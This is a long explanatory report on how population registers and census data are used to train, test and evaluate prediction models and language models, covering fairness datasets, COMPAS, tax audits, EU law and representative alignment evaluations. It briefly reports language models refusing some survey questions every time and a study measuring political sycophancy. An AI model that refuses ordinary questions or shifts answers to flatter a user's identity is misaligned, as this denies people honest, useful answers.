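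The median R² was 0.03. R² is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average for everybody and 1 for a perfect model. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement over a regression on the single most useful variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). But a regression on just sex and height at nine also reached 0.62 for height.

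The American study did not test registers. It covered 2,121 families, too few for a complex model to learn much from 15,000 variables, and it predicted outcomes six years ahead. Cantrell and colleagues expect that complex models may gain more from registers. PreFer's results support them, because its winning register model reached an R² of 0.35, against 0.15 for the simple demographic regression. The American study is better evidence against the belief that collecting thousands of facts about each person is enough to make their future predictable than it is against the use of registers.

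A German project suggests that a language model's earlier training can partly substitute for records on a large population. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 24 billion weights on the life histories of about 65,000 members of a German household survey, about a fiftieth of the number in life2vec. The model used each person's history up to a random point to predict the next recorded event and the person's age when it happened. It got both right 35 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for boosted trees. It got the type of event right 62 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent, so most of its advantage was in timing.

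Some of these events are easy to predict. For example, the end of military service nearly always follows its start. Liu and colleagues also did not compare their model with one trained on registers for the same task. But their result weakens the case for national data, because one reason for using it was that a transformer needs records from millions of people to learn from scratch what a job or a diagnosis means.

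### Where whole-population records could still matter

The strongest case for training on whole-population records is rare disease, as the Foresight researchers argued. In PreFer, gains became marginal at 100,000 records, which contain about 15,000 births. The same records would contain only 10 patients with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, while all 6 million would contain 600, so adding records should keep improving predictions well beyond 100,000. Foresight has no published results to test this, and Delphi-2M, a disease-forecasting model, was trained on UK Biobank volunteers rather than a whole population.

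However, having enough cases doesn't make a rare disease easy to predict. A model that finds 90 per cent of the 600 patients and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else would find 540 patients and raise about 60,000 false alarms. Such a model could help doctors choose whom to test among people who already have symptoms, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to contact in the whole population.

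An overall score can also hide gains for small groups. If a minority has 10,000 members among the 5.9 million people in PreFer, a model could improve greatly for them without noticeably changing the national F1. A survey test group of 395 would probably include at most one member of that minority, while the registers would include thousands. Researchers could measure these gains by plotting a separate learning curve for each group.

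The Danish registers cover every resident, but Savcisens and colleagues found that life2vec performed very differently for people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere. They suggest that the imbalance in numbers between the two groups may explain this. Poorer records could also contribute, since Sivak and colleagues note that migrants' education, for example, may be missing more often. More records of the same quality would help with the imbalance but would not supply the missing information.

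Free text could supply facts that codes leave out. The Book of Life puts register codes into words, so it adds no information. A doctor's note that a patient has stopped taking the pill because she wants a baby would add a new fact, similar to the information collected by the survey question that helped most in PreFer. The benefit would come from what the notes contain rather than from covering the whole population, so a model might learn to use them from a few hospitals. Notes are much harder to anonymise than codes, as the German courts have found with case files.

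The case for registers is stronger for predicting totals than for predicting individuals. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents in the PreFer age group and a model correctly gives each of them a 15 per cent chance of having a child. The model can't identify which residents will become parents, but the town can expect about 150 of them, and chance alone would usually move the total by no more than about 20. This is accurate enough to plan nursery places, but only if the errors are independent. A recession that led many couples to delay having children would push the errors in the same direction.

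For social programmes, better prediction may also matter less than providing more help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes studies in which a single variable, or only information about a neighbourhood or school district, did about as well as complex models.

The same 2025 paper also reports a theoretical result by Perdomo that when resources are very scarce, adding more typically does more good than targeting the existing ones better. If a city has 100 tutoring places for 1,000 struggling pupils, a national model might help it choose the 100 pupils better, but another 100 places would reach pupils who would miss out even if the choice were perfect.

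## Testing models against records of what happened

The Danish and Dutch teams used their registers both to train models and to score them. Researchers can also use the same records to score models trained only on other data.

Most of these tests measure ranking, calibration or both. A model ranks well if it gives higher risks to people who have the outcome than to people who don't. The usual measure of ranking is again the AUC. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome happens. If it gives 1,000 people a 30 per cent chance of losing their jobs and 300 lose them, it is calibrated for that group. If only 150 do, its risks are twice as high as they should be, even if the ranking was perfect. A charity choosing people for 100 places needs only the ranking, but a lender that sets interest rates by risk needs calibrated risks.

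### Fairness tests built on American surveys

Research on algorithmic fairness examines whether a model's errors fall evenly on different groups, and for years much of it relied on a dataset called Adult. The dataset has 48,842 rows from a March 1994 Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles and found Adult in 118, more than any other dataset.

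*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the file back to its source and found that the $50,000 cutoff distorts the results. The median American income in 1994 was $26,000, and about 89 per cent of women earned less than $50,000, so a program that predicts every woman earned less than that is right about 89 per cent of the time. A simple regression is 85 per cent accurate overall and 92.7 per cent accurate for women, but the higher figure for women mostly reflects how few of them earned more than $50,000. Moving the cutoff changed the gaps between groups and the apparent success of methods for closing them.

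Their replacement, Folktables, takes its questions from the American Community Survey. Participation is compulsory, and the Census Bureau publishes a sample of individual answers with only coarse locations. The 2018 data give these results:

| Question | People | Always giving the commoner answer | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000? | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance? | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
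| Same address a year ago? | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| In work? | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute over 20 minutes? | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

When a model was trained on data from one state and tested on another, its accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, with no clear pattern. More data did not close the racial gap in the share of high earners correctly identified. On the 1994 data, boosted trees identified 58.0 per cent of white high earners and 46.5 per cent of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. With data on about 1.6 million people from 2018, the figures were 66.5 and 51.7 per cent, a gap of 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues explain that a few facts about a person can't determine their income, so some errors remain however much data a model is trained on, and unequal incomes make those errors fall unevenly.

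### Language models as risk estimators

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, a test for language models built from the same survey. The software writes each person's row as a short list of sentences ("Age is: 50 years old") and asks the model whether the person's income is above or below $50,000. The score is the probability the model assigns to one answer letter, divided by the total probability it assigns to both.

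One study tested 17 models on data from 160,000 people without any fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini ranked people more accurately (AUC 0.85) than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million survey responses (0.79), but less accurately than boosted trees trained on the same responses (0.90).

GPT-4o mini's stated risks differed from the actual shares by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.03 for the regression. Models tuned to follow instructions gave probabilities near 0 or 1 even when the facts left the answer uncertain, while the untuned versions stayed close to 0.5. Asking GPT-4o mini for a probability as a number instead of a letter cut the average difference to 0.05 but made its ranking slightly worse.

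The test also found racial differences that an accuracy score would not show. The largest gap was in the tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most models had smaller gaps, and some untuned ones erred in the opposite direction.

All these models are now old. Later work covered more datasets but also used small models. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 31 datasets and again found good ranking but poor calibration, with predicted risks that were often systematically too high or too low. More extreme predictions were more often right, so a user could act on those and leave the rest to a person. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* examines the danger that employers or lenders using similar models will all reject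 the same person. It tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models did resemble each other but rarely all rejected the same person.

### Broward County's criminal records and COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used it to help decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters matched the scores by name and date of birth with about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

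The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated every score above "low" as a prediction of it, which gives these results for 6,150 people:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
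| Arrested again, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for both groups, which is roughly what the last row shows. Each was right about its own measure, and the measures are tied together:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

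Suppose COMPAS had a precision of 61 per cent and a recall of 63 per cent for both Black and white defendants. If police rearrested 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants, COMPAS would still wrongly rate as higher-risk 42 per cent of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 26 per cent of the white defendants who were not. When rearrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can equalise precision, recall and this error rate.

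The dispute therefore depends heavily on p, which comes from the records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had miscalculated it. They dropped people observed for less than two years unless police had arrested them again. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the file, and removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction does not affect ProPublica's comparison of false positives, which counts only people without a new arrest.

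A larger objection is that the data record arrests rather than offences. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that data like these are a poor benchmark because policing differs between places and groups. Suppose 40 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and police catch 20 in one and 10 in the other. A model that predicts offences perfectly would look biased against the second neighbourhood. The file also doesn't show what detained people would have done if released.

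The error can go in either direction. Minorities in the US face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, so many researchers have preferred to count only violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested that choice in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, police arrested white offenders at a higher rate, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Correcting the COMPAS data would require a different adjustment for each crime and place, and the police figures don't include unreported crimes.

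### Tax audits and the value of random checks

A tax agency has a similar problem, since it learns who underpaid mainly from the returns it chooses to audit. But the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also audits some returns at random, which shows what it would have found among people it normally leaves alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of audit record. Tax secrecy usually keeps outsiders from seeing such records, but Treasury economists worked with the Stanford team. The data covered more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for tax year 2014, according to Stanford HAI (2023).

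The IRS doesn't record race, so the team estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and addresses. It then calculated the disparity in two ways that err in opposite directions. Suppose taxpayers fall into two equal groups, and the IRS audits 1.3 per cent of those who are 80 per cent likely to be Black and 0.6 per cent of those who are 10 per cent likely.

- **Sharing out the audits.** Crediting each audit to the two races in proportion to the probabilities gives audit rates of about 1.22 and 0.73 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. This understates the disparity because both halves contain a mixture of people.
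- **Extending the trend.** Drawing a line through the two halves out to people who are certainly Black or certainly not gives 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, a ratio of 3. This overstates the disparity if the IRS also audits other residents of mostly Black areas more often.

In the real data, Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as non-Black taxpayers to be audited, although nobody at the IRS selected returns by race. This range holds only if the errors run in the assumed directions, which depends on how audits relate to names and addresses.

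Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. To find out why, the team trained its own selection models on the random audits. A model designed to find the largest amounts of unpaid tax would not have picked Black claimants more often than others, but models designed to avoid audits that find nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, would have. This is much stronger evidence than the COMPAS file provides, because the random audits include outcomes for people the ordinary process would have skipped.

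### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Delphi-2M predicts when a person will develop each of more than 1,000 diseases, based on the diseases they have already had. Its makers adapted the design of a GPT language model and trained it on data from 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers. They then tested it on the records of 1.9 million Danes without changing its weights. Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the researchers, told Borfitz (2025) that there was only "a very marginal loss in prediction".

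The Danish register is a hard test for Delphi-2M because it has its own coding habits and covers a general population that is less healthy than the British volunteers whose data trained the model. Moritz Gerstung, who led the work, says in ScienceNews.dk's *A ChatGPT for your health* that to do well on this test, the model must have learned real features of disease rather than quirks of the British data. That is a fair conclusion about ranking, but a model trained on healthy volunteers could rank Danes correctly and still underestimate how many of them will fall ill. Denmark and Britain are also both rich countries with public health services, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would work in India or Nigeria. According to Nature Asia, the researchers warn that Delphi-2M reflects the biases in its training data and needs more validation before doctors use it to make decisions.

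Denmark got an assessment of the model on its own population, and the model learned nothing from the Danish patients.

### Wrong labels, missing people and leaked answers

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters, as can happen when arrests are used to measure crime. It also affected an American healthcare algorithm that used patients' costs to stand in for their need for care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed a test against billing records. But at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses this case to explain why high accuracy doesn't make a model fit for its purpose.

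They also describe a less obvious error, which arises when past decisions changed the outcomes. Suppose social workers helped 60 of 100 children with similar files, and 10 per cent of those 60 later came to harm, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The records show 18 cases of harm, so a model scores well on a test if it gives these children a risk of 18 per cent. But a social worker deciding whether to close a case needs to know the risk without help, which is 30 per cent. Training and testing only on children who got no help corrects the error, provided the two groups didn't differ in ways the files don't record.

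Language models that write such analyses often miss this problem. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code. When the request gave no hint of the problem, the newest five handled it in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of healthcare responses. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the code was right at least 99 per cent of the time.

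Records that leave people out cause a different kind of error, because a test can't measure how a model performs on people who aren't in the data. Defendants in detention are missing from COMPAS, and Danes who avoid doctors look healthy in the hospital register. Recorded attributes can also be unreliable. Researchers have used German Credit, the third most common dataset in the survey by Fabris and colleagues, to test for sex discrimination, even though sex can't be reliably recovered from it.

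Models may also have trained on the answers in public files. The Adult dataset has been online since 1996, and ProPublica put its COMPAS data on GitHub. Bordt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised several popular tables word for word, and that language models did better on tables they had seen in training. Confidential registers are useful here because nobody can download them. A statistical office could also test every model on last year's outcomes, which cannot appear in training data collected before they occurred.

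### The case for allowing evaluation before training

Several of these projects needed confidential records only for scoring, and there is a reasonable argument that governments should approve such uses more readily than training:

1. The model goes to the data, so no records leave the secure environment.
2. Only scores leave, and they reveal almost nothing about any one person.
3. The evaluation makes no new model from the records, so nobody can later put one to another use.
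4. Most of the harm in reusing records comes from what leaves the environment.

The first premise is true of Delphi-2M and of any model whose weights the evaluator can install. For instance, *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) describes a test of how well Qwen3-8B, an open language model, predicts whether patients survived for 90 days. The premise is false for a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers. Cruz and colleagues could send survey rows to OpenAI because the Census Bureau had already published them. Doing the same with hospital records would give the company each patient's history, which it might keep or even train on.

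Each way around this has a drawback. The developer could install a copy of the model inside the secure environment, but only if it trusts the operator with the weights and the operator has enough computing power. An agency could rent a private copy from a cloud company under a contract that forbids keeping the inputs, but the records would still leave the agency's own system. The evaluator could also compare the model's answers with anonymous statistics, as European health data law already allows, but that tests only whether the model gets the averages right.

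Accuracy scores can reveal a person's record unless someone limits them. Suppose a tester runs a program twice on the life2vec test group, changing only its prediction about one person. If the exact accuracy rises at all, the new prediction was right, and the tester has learned that person's outcome. Rounding scores to the nearest tenth of a point or limiting the number of runs usually prevents this. Scores for very small groups need the same output checks as any other table.

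On the third premise, a test does pass some information to the developer, who may use it to choose between versions of a model, but the amount is tiny. Picking the best of 1,024 versions conveys at most 10 bits about the whole dataset, while a model's weights may take up billions of bits. A bigger difficulty is that good evaluations often involve some training. Cruz and colleagues needed boosted trees to show what score was achievable, and the tax study used selection models trained on the random audits. A rule for evaluations would have to let researchers train such models inside the environment and delete them afterwards.

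The fourth premise is the weakest. A person who doesn't want her medical history to help an insurer will object just as much if only a score is released, and a good score can help a company sell a harmful product. European health data law also treats testing and training alike. It lists both as permitted purposes, and its opt-out covers both. The argument therefore supports faster approval and lighter output checks when the evaluator can install the model, fixes it in advance and releases only coarse scores, but it doesn't justify approving a model without asking what it is for.

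### Sensitive data in bias tests under the EU AI Act

A developer can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. The GDPR's general ban on processing health data also covers ethnicity and religion, so European developers had a legal reason not to check for these differences. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims. They could process sensitive data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They had to restrict access to the data, delete them once they had corrected the bias, and not share them with other parties. The ban on sharing would rule out sending the data to a model hosted by another party.

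In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would extend the exception and was a companion to the bill that would amend the data protection rules. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies replied in January 2026 that such data should still be used only when strictly necessary. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the final agreement restored that standard, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* says the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

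The exception is now in a new Article 4a. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it keeps the main safeguards and also covers the providers and users of other AI systems and models, so the maker of a general chatbot may be able to rely on it. The duties on high-risk systems now start later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. Developers may therefore use sensitive data to test for bias well before the law requires many of them to check for it.

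Article 4a permits a developer to process such data but doesn't oblige any public body to supply them. A Danish bank that wants to know whether its credit model treats immigrants fairly still has to find out which customers are immigrants. The bank could ask them, or, if the law allowed the link, Statistics Denmark could join the bank's predictions to the population register inside its own environment and return only the error rates by country of birth.

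## Census data and representative alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its makers, its users or the public intend. When the standard is what the public wants, evaluators have to ask people, because registers record events such as illnesses and births, not opinions on whether a chatbot gave a good answer about grief or euthanasia. Evaluators usually ask a few hundred or a few thousand people and use census figures to argue that this sample represents the wider population.

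### Representative of whom, and in what

A sample is representative if it matches a named population in the features that matter to the question. Evaluators often don't name the population. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviews 63 studies that used invented people to train or test language models. Of these studies, 43 per cent targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35 per cent explicitly discussed representativeness.

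The population a survey should represent depends on the question being asked. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Researchers normally weight such samples to match all adults in the census, but here that would have shifted the results towards the profile of people who don't use AI. If the question were whether benefits offices should replace their phone lines with a chatbot, all adults would be the right population, because the change would affect non-users too.

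Evaluators also have to decide what the model should represent. Suppose Maja, the Danish hairdresser, asks a chatbot whether to give up work to look after her mother. A test of views would compare the answer with what Danes think about a daughter's duty to a parent. A test of circumstances would check whether the model can realistically estimate a hairdresser's income, as the tests on American survey rows did. A test of treatment would ask the same question as a hairdresser and as a surgeon and compare the quality of the advice. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

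*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes a treatment test that varies the identity and opinion a user mentions and measures how much the political lean of the reply shifts. Three language models score the lean. In the condition where they agreed least, their average score correlated at 0.63 with human ratings, so the scores are a better guide to the direction of a shift than to its size.

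A test of how an AI system treats different groups should include equal numbers from each group and use census shares only to combine the results into a national figure. A sample of 1,000 people in census proportions includes only 10 members of a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population, which is too few to tell good service from bad.

### Quotas, weights and the effective sample

Recruiters can use census figures to set quotas. If women over 65 make up 10 per cent of adults, a sample of 1,000 should include 100 of them. Recruiters fill the quota with whoever volunteers, so the sample is not random. In countries with a population register, a survey organisation can draw names from it at random, so every resident has a known chance of being invited.

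Census figures can also correct a sample afterwards through post-stratification, the same reweighting that can offset some of the bias from opt-outs:

weighted score = Σ (N_g / N) × p_g

Here N_g / N is the share of group g in the population, and p_g is the share of raters in that group who approve. In practice each rater gets a weight, which is the group's population share divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 1,000 raters judge a model's answers:

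| Group | Raters | Share of raters | Census share | Weight | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 800 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 80% |
| 50 and over | 200 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 50% |

The raw score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 per cent. Weighted by census shares, it is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 per cent.

The correction reduces precision, because the result now leans heavily on 200 people. The statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures the loss:

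n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.75² + 200 × 2²) = 1,000,000 / 1,250 = 800

The 1,000 raters give about the same precision as 800 raters who matched the census from the start, and the margin of error rises from 2.9 to 3.2 points. More extreme weights reduce precision severely. If only 20 of the raters were 50 or over, each would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample would fall to about 120. Partly for this reason, polling authorities sometimes cap weights. South Korea's election-polling standards allow weights from 0.7 to 1.5 for sex, age and region (Song and Hong, 2026, *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*), so the older raters' weight of 2 would be too high.

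Adding features makes the groups smaller. Two sexes, six age bands and the 17 Korean provinces make 204 groups, or about five people each in a sample of 1,000. Evaluators then often use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the totals for sex, then age, then region, and repeats until all of them fit. Raking needs only the separate totals, so it would still work if the 2026 American limits on detailed census tables left evaluators without combined totals. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a Swiss survey, recruited to quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers with census-based data that also covered education.

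### What evaluations with real people have found

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned 1,498 questions from American opinion polls into a test called OpinionQA. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the survey-weighted answers of the public and of 60 groups within it. Their measure accounts for the order of the answers, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does.

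"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" found that the views of the nine models it tested differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models that developers had tuned with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and all nine poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people. One OpenAI model's answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent. These models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

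In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 47 questions from the European Social Survey. They compared the models' answers with those of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries, weighted to correct for who took part. For each respondent and question, they divided the distance between the model's answer and the respondent's by the number of options, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a score. The models' answers were again closer to those of richer and more educated people. Among social groups, the models matched Muslims least, with a score 0.035 below average. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, 0.09, was wider than any gap between social groups.

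The team then reweighted each country to match the whole survey's mix of social characteristics. If Bulgaria scored low only because its people were poorer or more religious, this should have closed most of the gap, but the differences between countries hardly changed. Country and 15 personal characteristics, more than most pollsters weight by, together explained only 28 to 43 per cent of the variation in individuals' agreement scores, depending on the model.

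This kind of score also favors models that choose middle answers. If people spread evenly across a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76, and one that always answers 5 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average and tends to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues found that extreme answers by respondents did not explain their main results. They also had to drop eight questions that at least one model refused every time. Most of these were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the comparison leaves out some of the subjects on which people disagree most.

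For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. The British and American samples, about 300 people each, were recruited using quotas for age, ethnicity and gender based on simplified census data. They still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the team could correct this only partly.

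Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate panels choosing one model for everybody. Small panels were more likely than large ones to pick a model that the population rated lower. In the American data, all-male panels tended to choose models that served the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed panels. All-white panels chose models that were slightly better than mixed panels' choices for the population on average, but worse for non-white people. Even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a person's favourite among the four they saw.

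### Which answers people can choose from

The people in a sample can match the census perfectly and still be offered no response they like. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) used nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. One of its examples is a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one.

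The researchers wrote replies that ranged from traditional to secular values and from individual freedom to economic and physical security. People in every country chose widely different replies. The researchers then collected models' replies to the same messages. The English replies of all 21 models fell almost entirely at the secular and individualist ends of these ranges, where only 41 per cent of people's preferences lay. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, four replies from the same model included none that leaned towards tradition or none that leaned towards security.

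Developers who train a model on people's choices usually have them choose between replies that models wrote. If every reply is secular, a devout rater's choice reveals nothing about faith, even if recruiters carefully matched the raters to the census. A team mostly from Meta found that asking one model to write four replies with different values worked better than collecting replies from 21 models. Meta has released 233,319 comparisons collected this way.

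### Public input at AI companies

AI companies have also asked the public directly for its views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method, which Anthropic helped develop, for turning those views into rules and training a model to follow them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

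The 80 per cent figure depends partly on the ranking model. OpenAI points out that earlier training on human preferences probably influences how that model interprets the rules, so some of the agreement may come from its training and not from the Spec. Participants also had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The company adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. The exercise gave the company useful examples of disagreement, but it can't show what any country's population wants.

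Developers could also apply census quotas to the ratings they use in training. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Developers can train only on ratings from a panel that meets the quotas, or they can keep every rater and weight each one by their chance of being picked for such a panel. Neither method adds the views of people who never signed up as raters.

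### Simulated people built from census tables

Recruiting people is expensive, so some evaluators ask a language model to answer as an invented person. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million such personas for training and evaluating AI systems. A statistical model generates basic attributes, such as age, place and occupation, that follow American census and labour statistics, and language models write a description around them. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, report that the full Nemotron-Personas collection has about 53 million personas covering seven countries, and NVIDIA uses it in training its own models.

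Matching official totals is easier than matching the population. In a town with 100 men and 100 women, 19 of the 20 welders might be men. A set of 100 male and 100 female personas with 10 welders of each sex would match the town's totals for men, women and welders, but it would have 10 female welders instead of one.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found errors of this kind in the Korean personas. The personas' totals for age, sex and province were close to the official ones, but women's share of male-dominated occupations was two to three times too high. Military service barely varied with age, even though South Korea conscripts young men. The shares of engineering and humanities graduates working in one class of industrial jobs differed by 14.8 percentage points in a survey of real graduates but by only 1 point among the personas. NVIDIA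 had stated in the dataset's documentation that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, so readers could have expected errors in these combinations.

The measured error also depends on which official figures are used. Song and Hong compared the same million Korean persona records with different statistics and calculated the largest possible error in any group's share. It was 1.81 percentage points against the resident register for April 2026 and 0.56 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register includes citizens who live abroad, while the census figure doesn't, and the population had aged between the two dates. A small error against a single unnamed table is therefore little evidence of how well the personas match the country at the time of use.

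### Whether simulated people answer as real people do

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) expressed a simulator's accuracy as an equivalent number of real respondents. Their formula is r = V / G, where V is the average variance of one random person's answer and G is the simulator's mean squared error. A simulator with r = 23 predicts national results about as accurately as a random poll of 23 people. Such a poll would typically miss by about 10 points on a question that splits 60 to 40.

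The team ran sixteen language models on 961 older survey questions, and the models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. On 250 questions that pollsters asked in October and November 2026, after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49. Those polls came mainly from the US and Western Europe, where all the models do better. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents. Simulation is therefore weakest for populations that are underrepresented online.

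Running more models does not help much, because they make the same mistakes. On the older questions, all sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

Real answers improve the simulation far more. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a survey of 31 respondents when it had no results from the poll, and about 50 when it had the results for half of the other questions. For subgroups such as older voters, the equivalent sample size rose from 27 to 163 once the model had the overall result for the same question. A simulator can therefore extend a real survey, but only after receiving some of its results.

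These tests concern averages for whole groups, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) examined individuals. It gave two models profiles of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey and asked for each person's answers to 15 attitude questions. The correlation between simulated and real answers was only 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The profiles accounted for 19 per cent of the total variation in real people's answers, but they produced variation in the models' answers equal to 62 per cent of that total with Gemini and 47 per cent with GPT-5-mini. Running the models repeatedly did not reproduce the differences between real people with the same profile, because the repeated answers varied only 12 per cent as much.

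As a result, simulated people agree with each other too much. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) asked people to choose two options from a list on environmental questions. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent for two such people simulated by GPT-6 Sol. If a third of older women dislike a chatbot's answer, a simulated panel may show nearly all older women approving, and the evaluation would miss the disagreement it was meant to find.

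*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that reweighting simulated panels to match their population totals barely changed the average error, which fell from 10.64 points to 10.60. The error comes from how the model answers for each demographic group, and reweighting only changes how much each group counts.

Simulation does better on the direction of group differences. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group and its national average. They got the direction right about 79 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a statistical model that used only demographics. The gap is small enough that an evaluator who only needs the direction of the differences should try the cheaper statistical model first.

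### Whether official data make an evaluation representative

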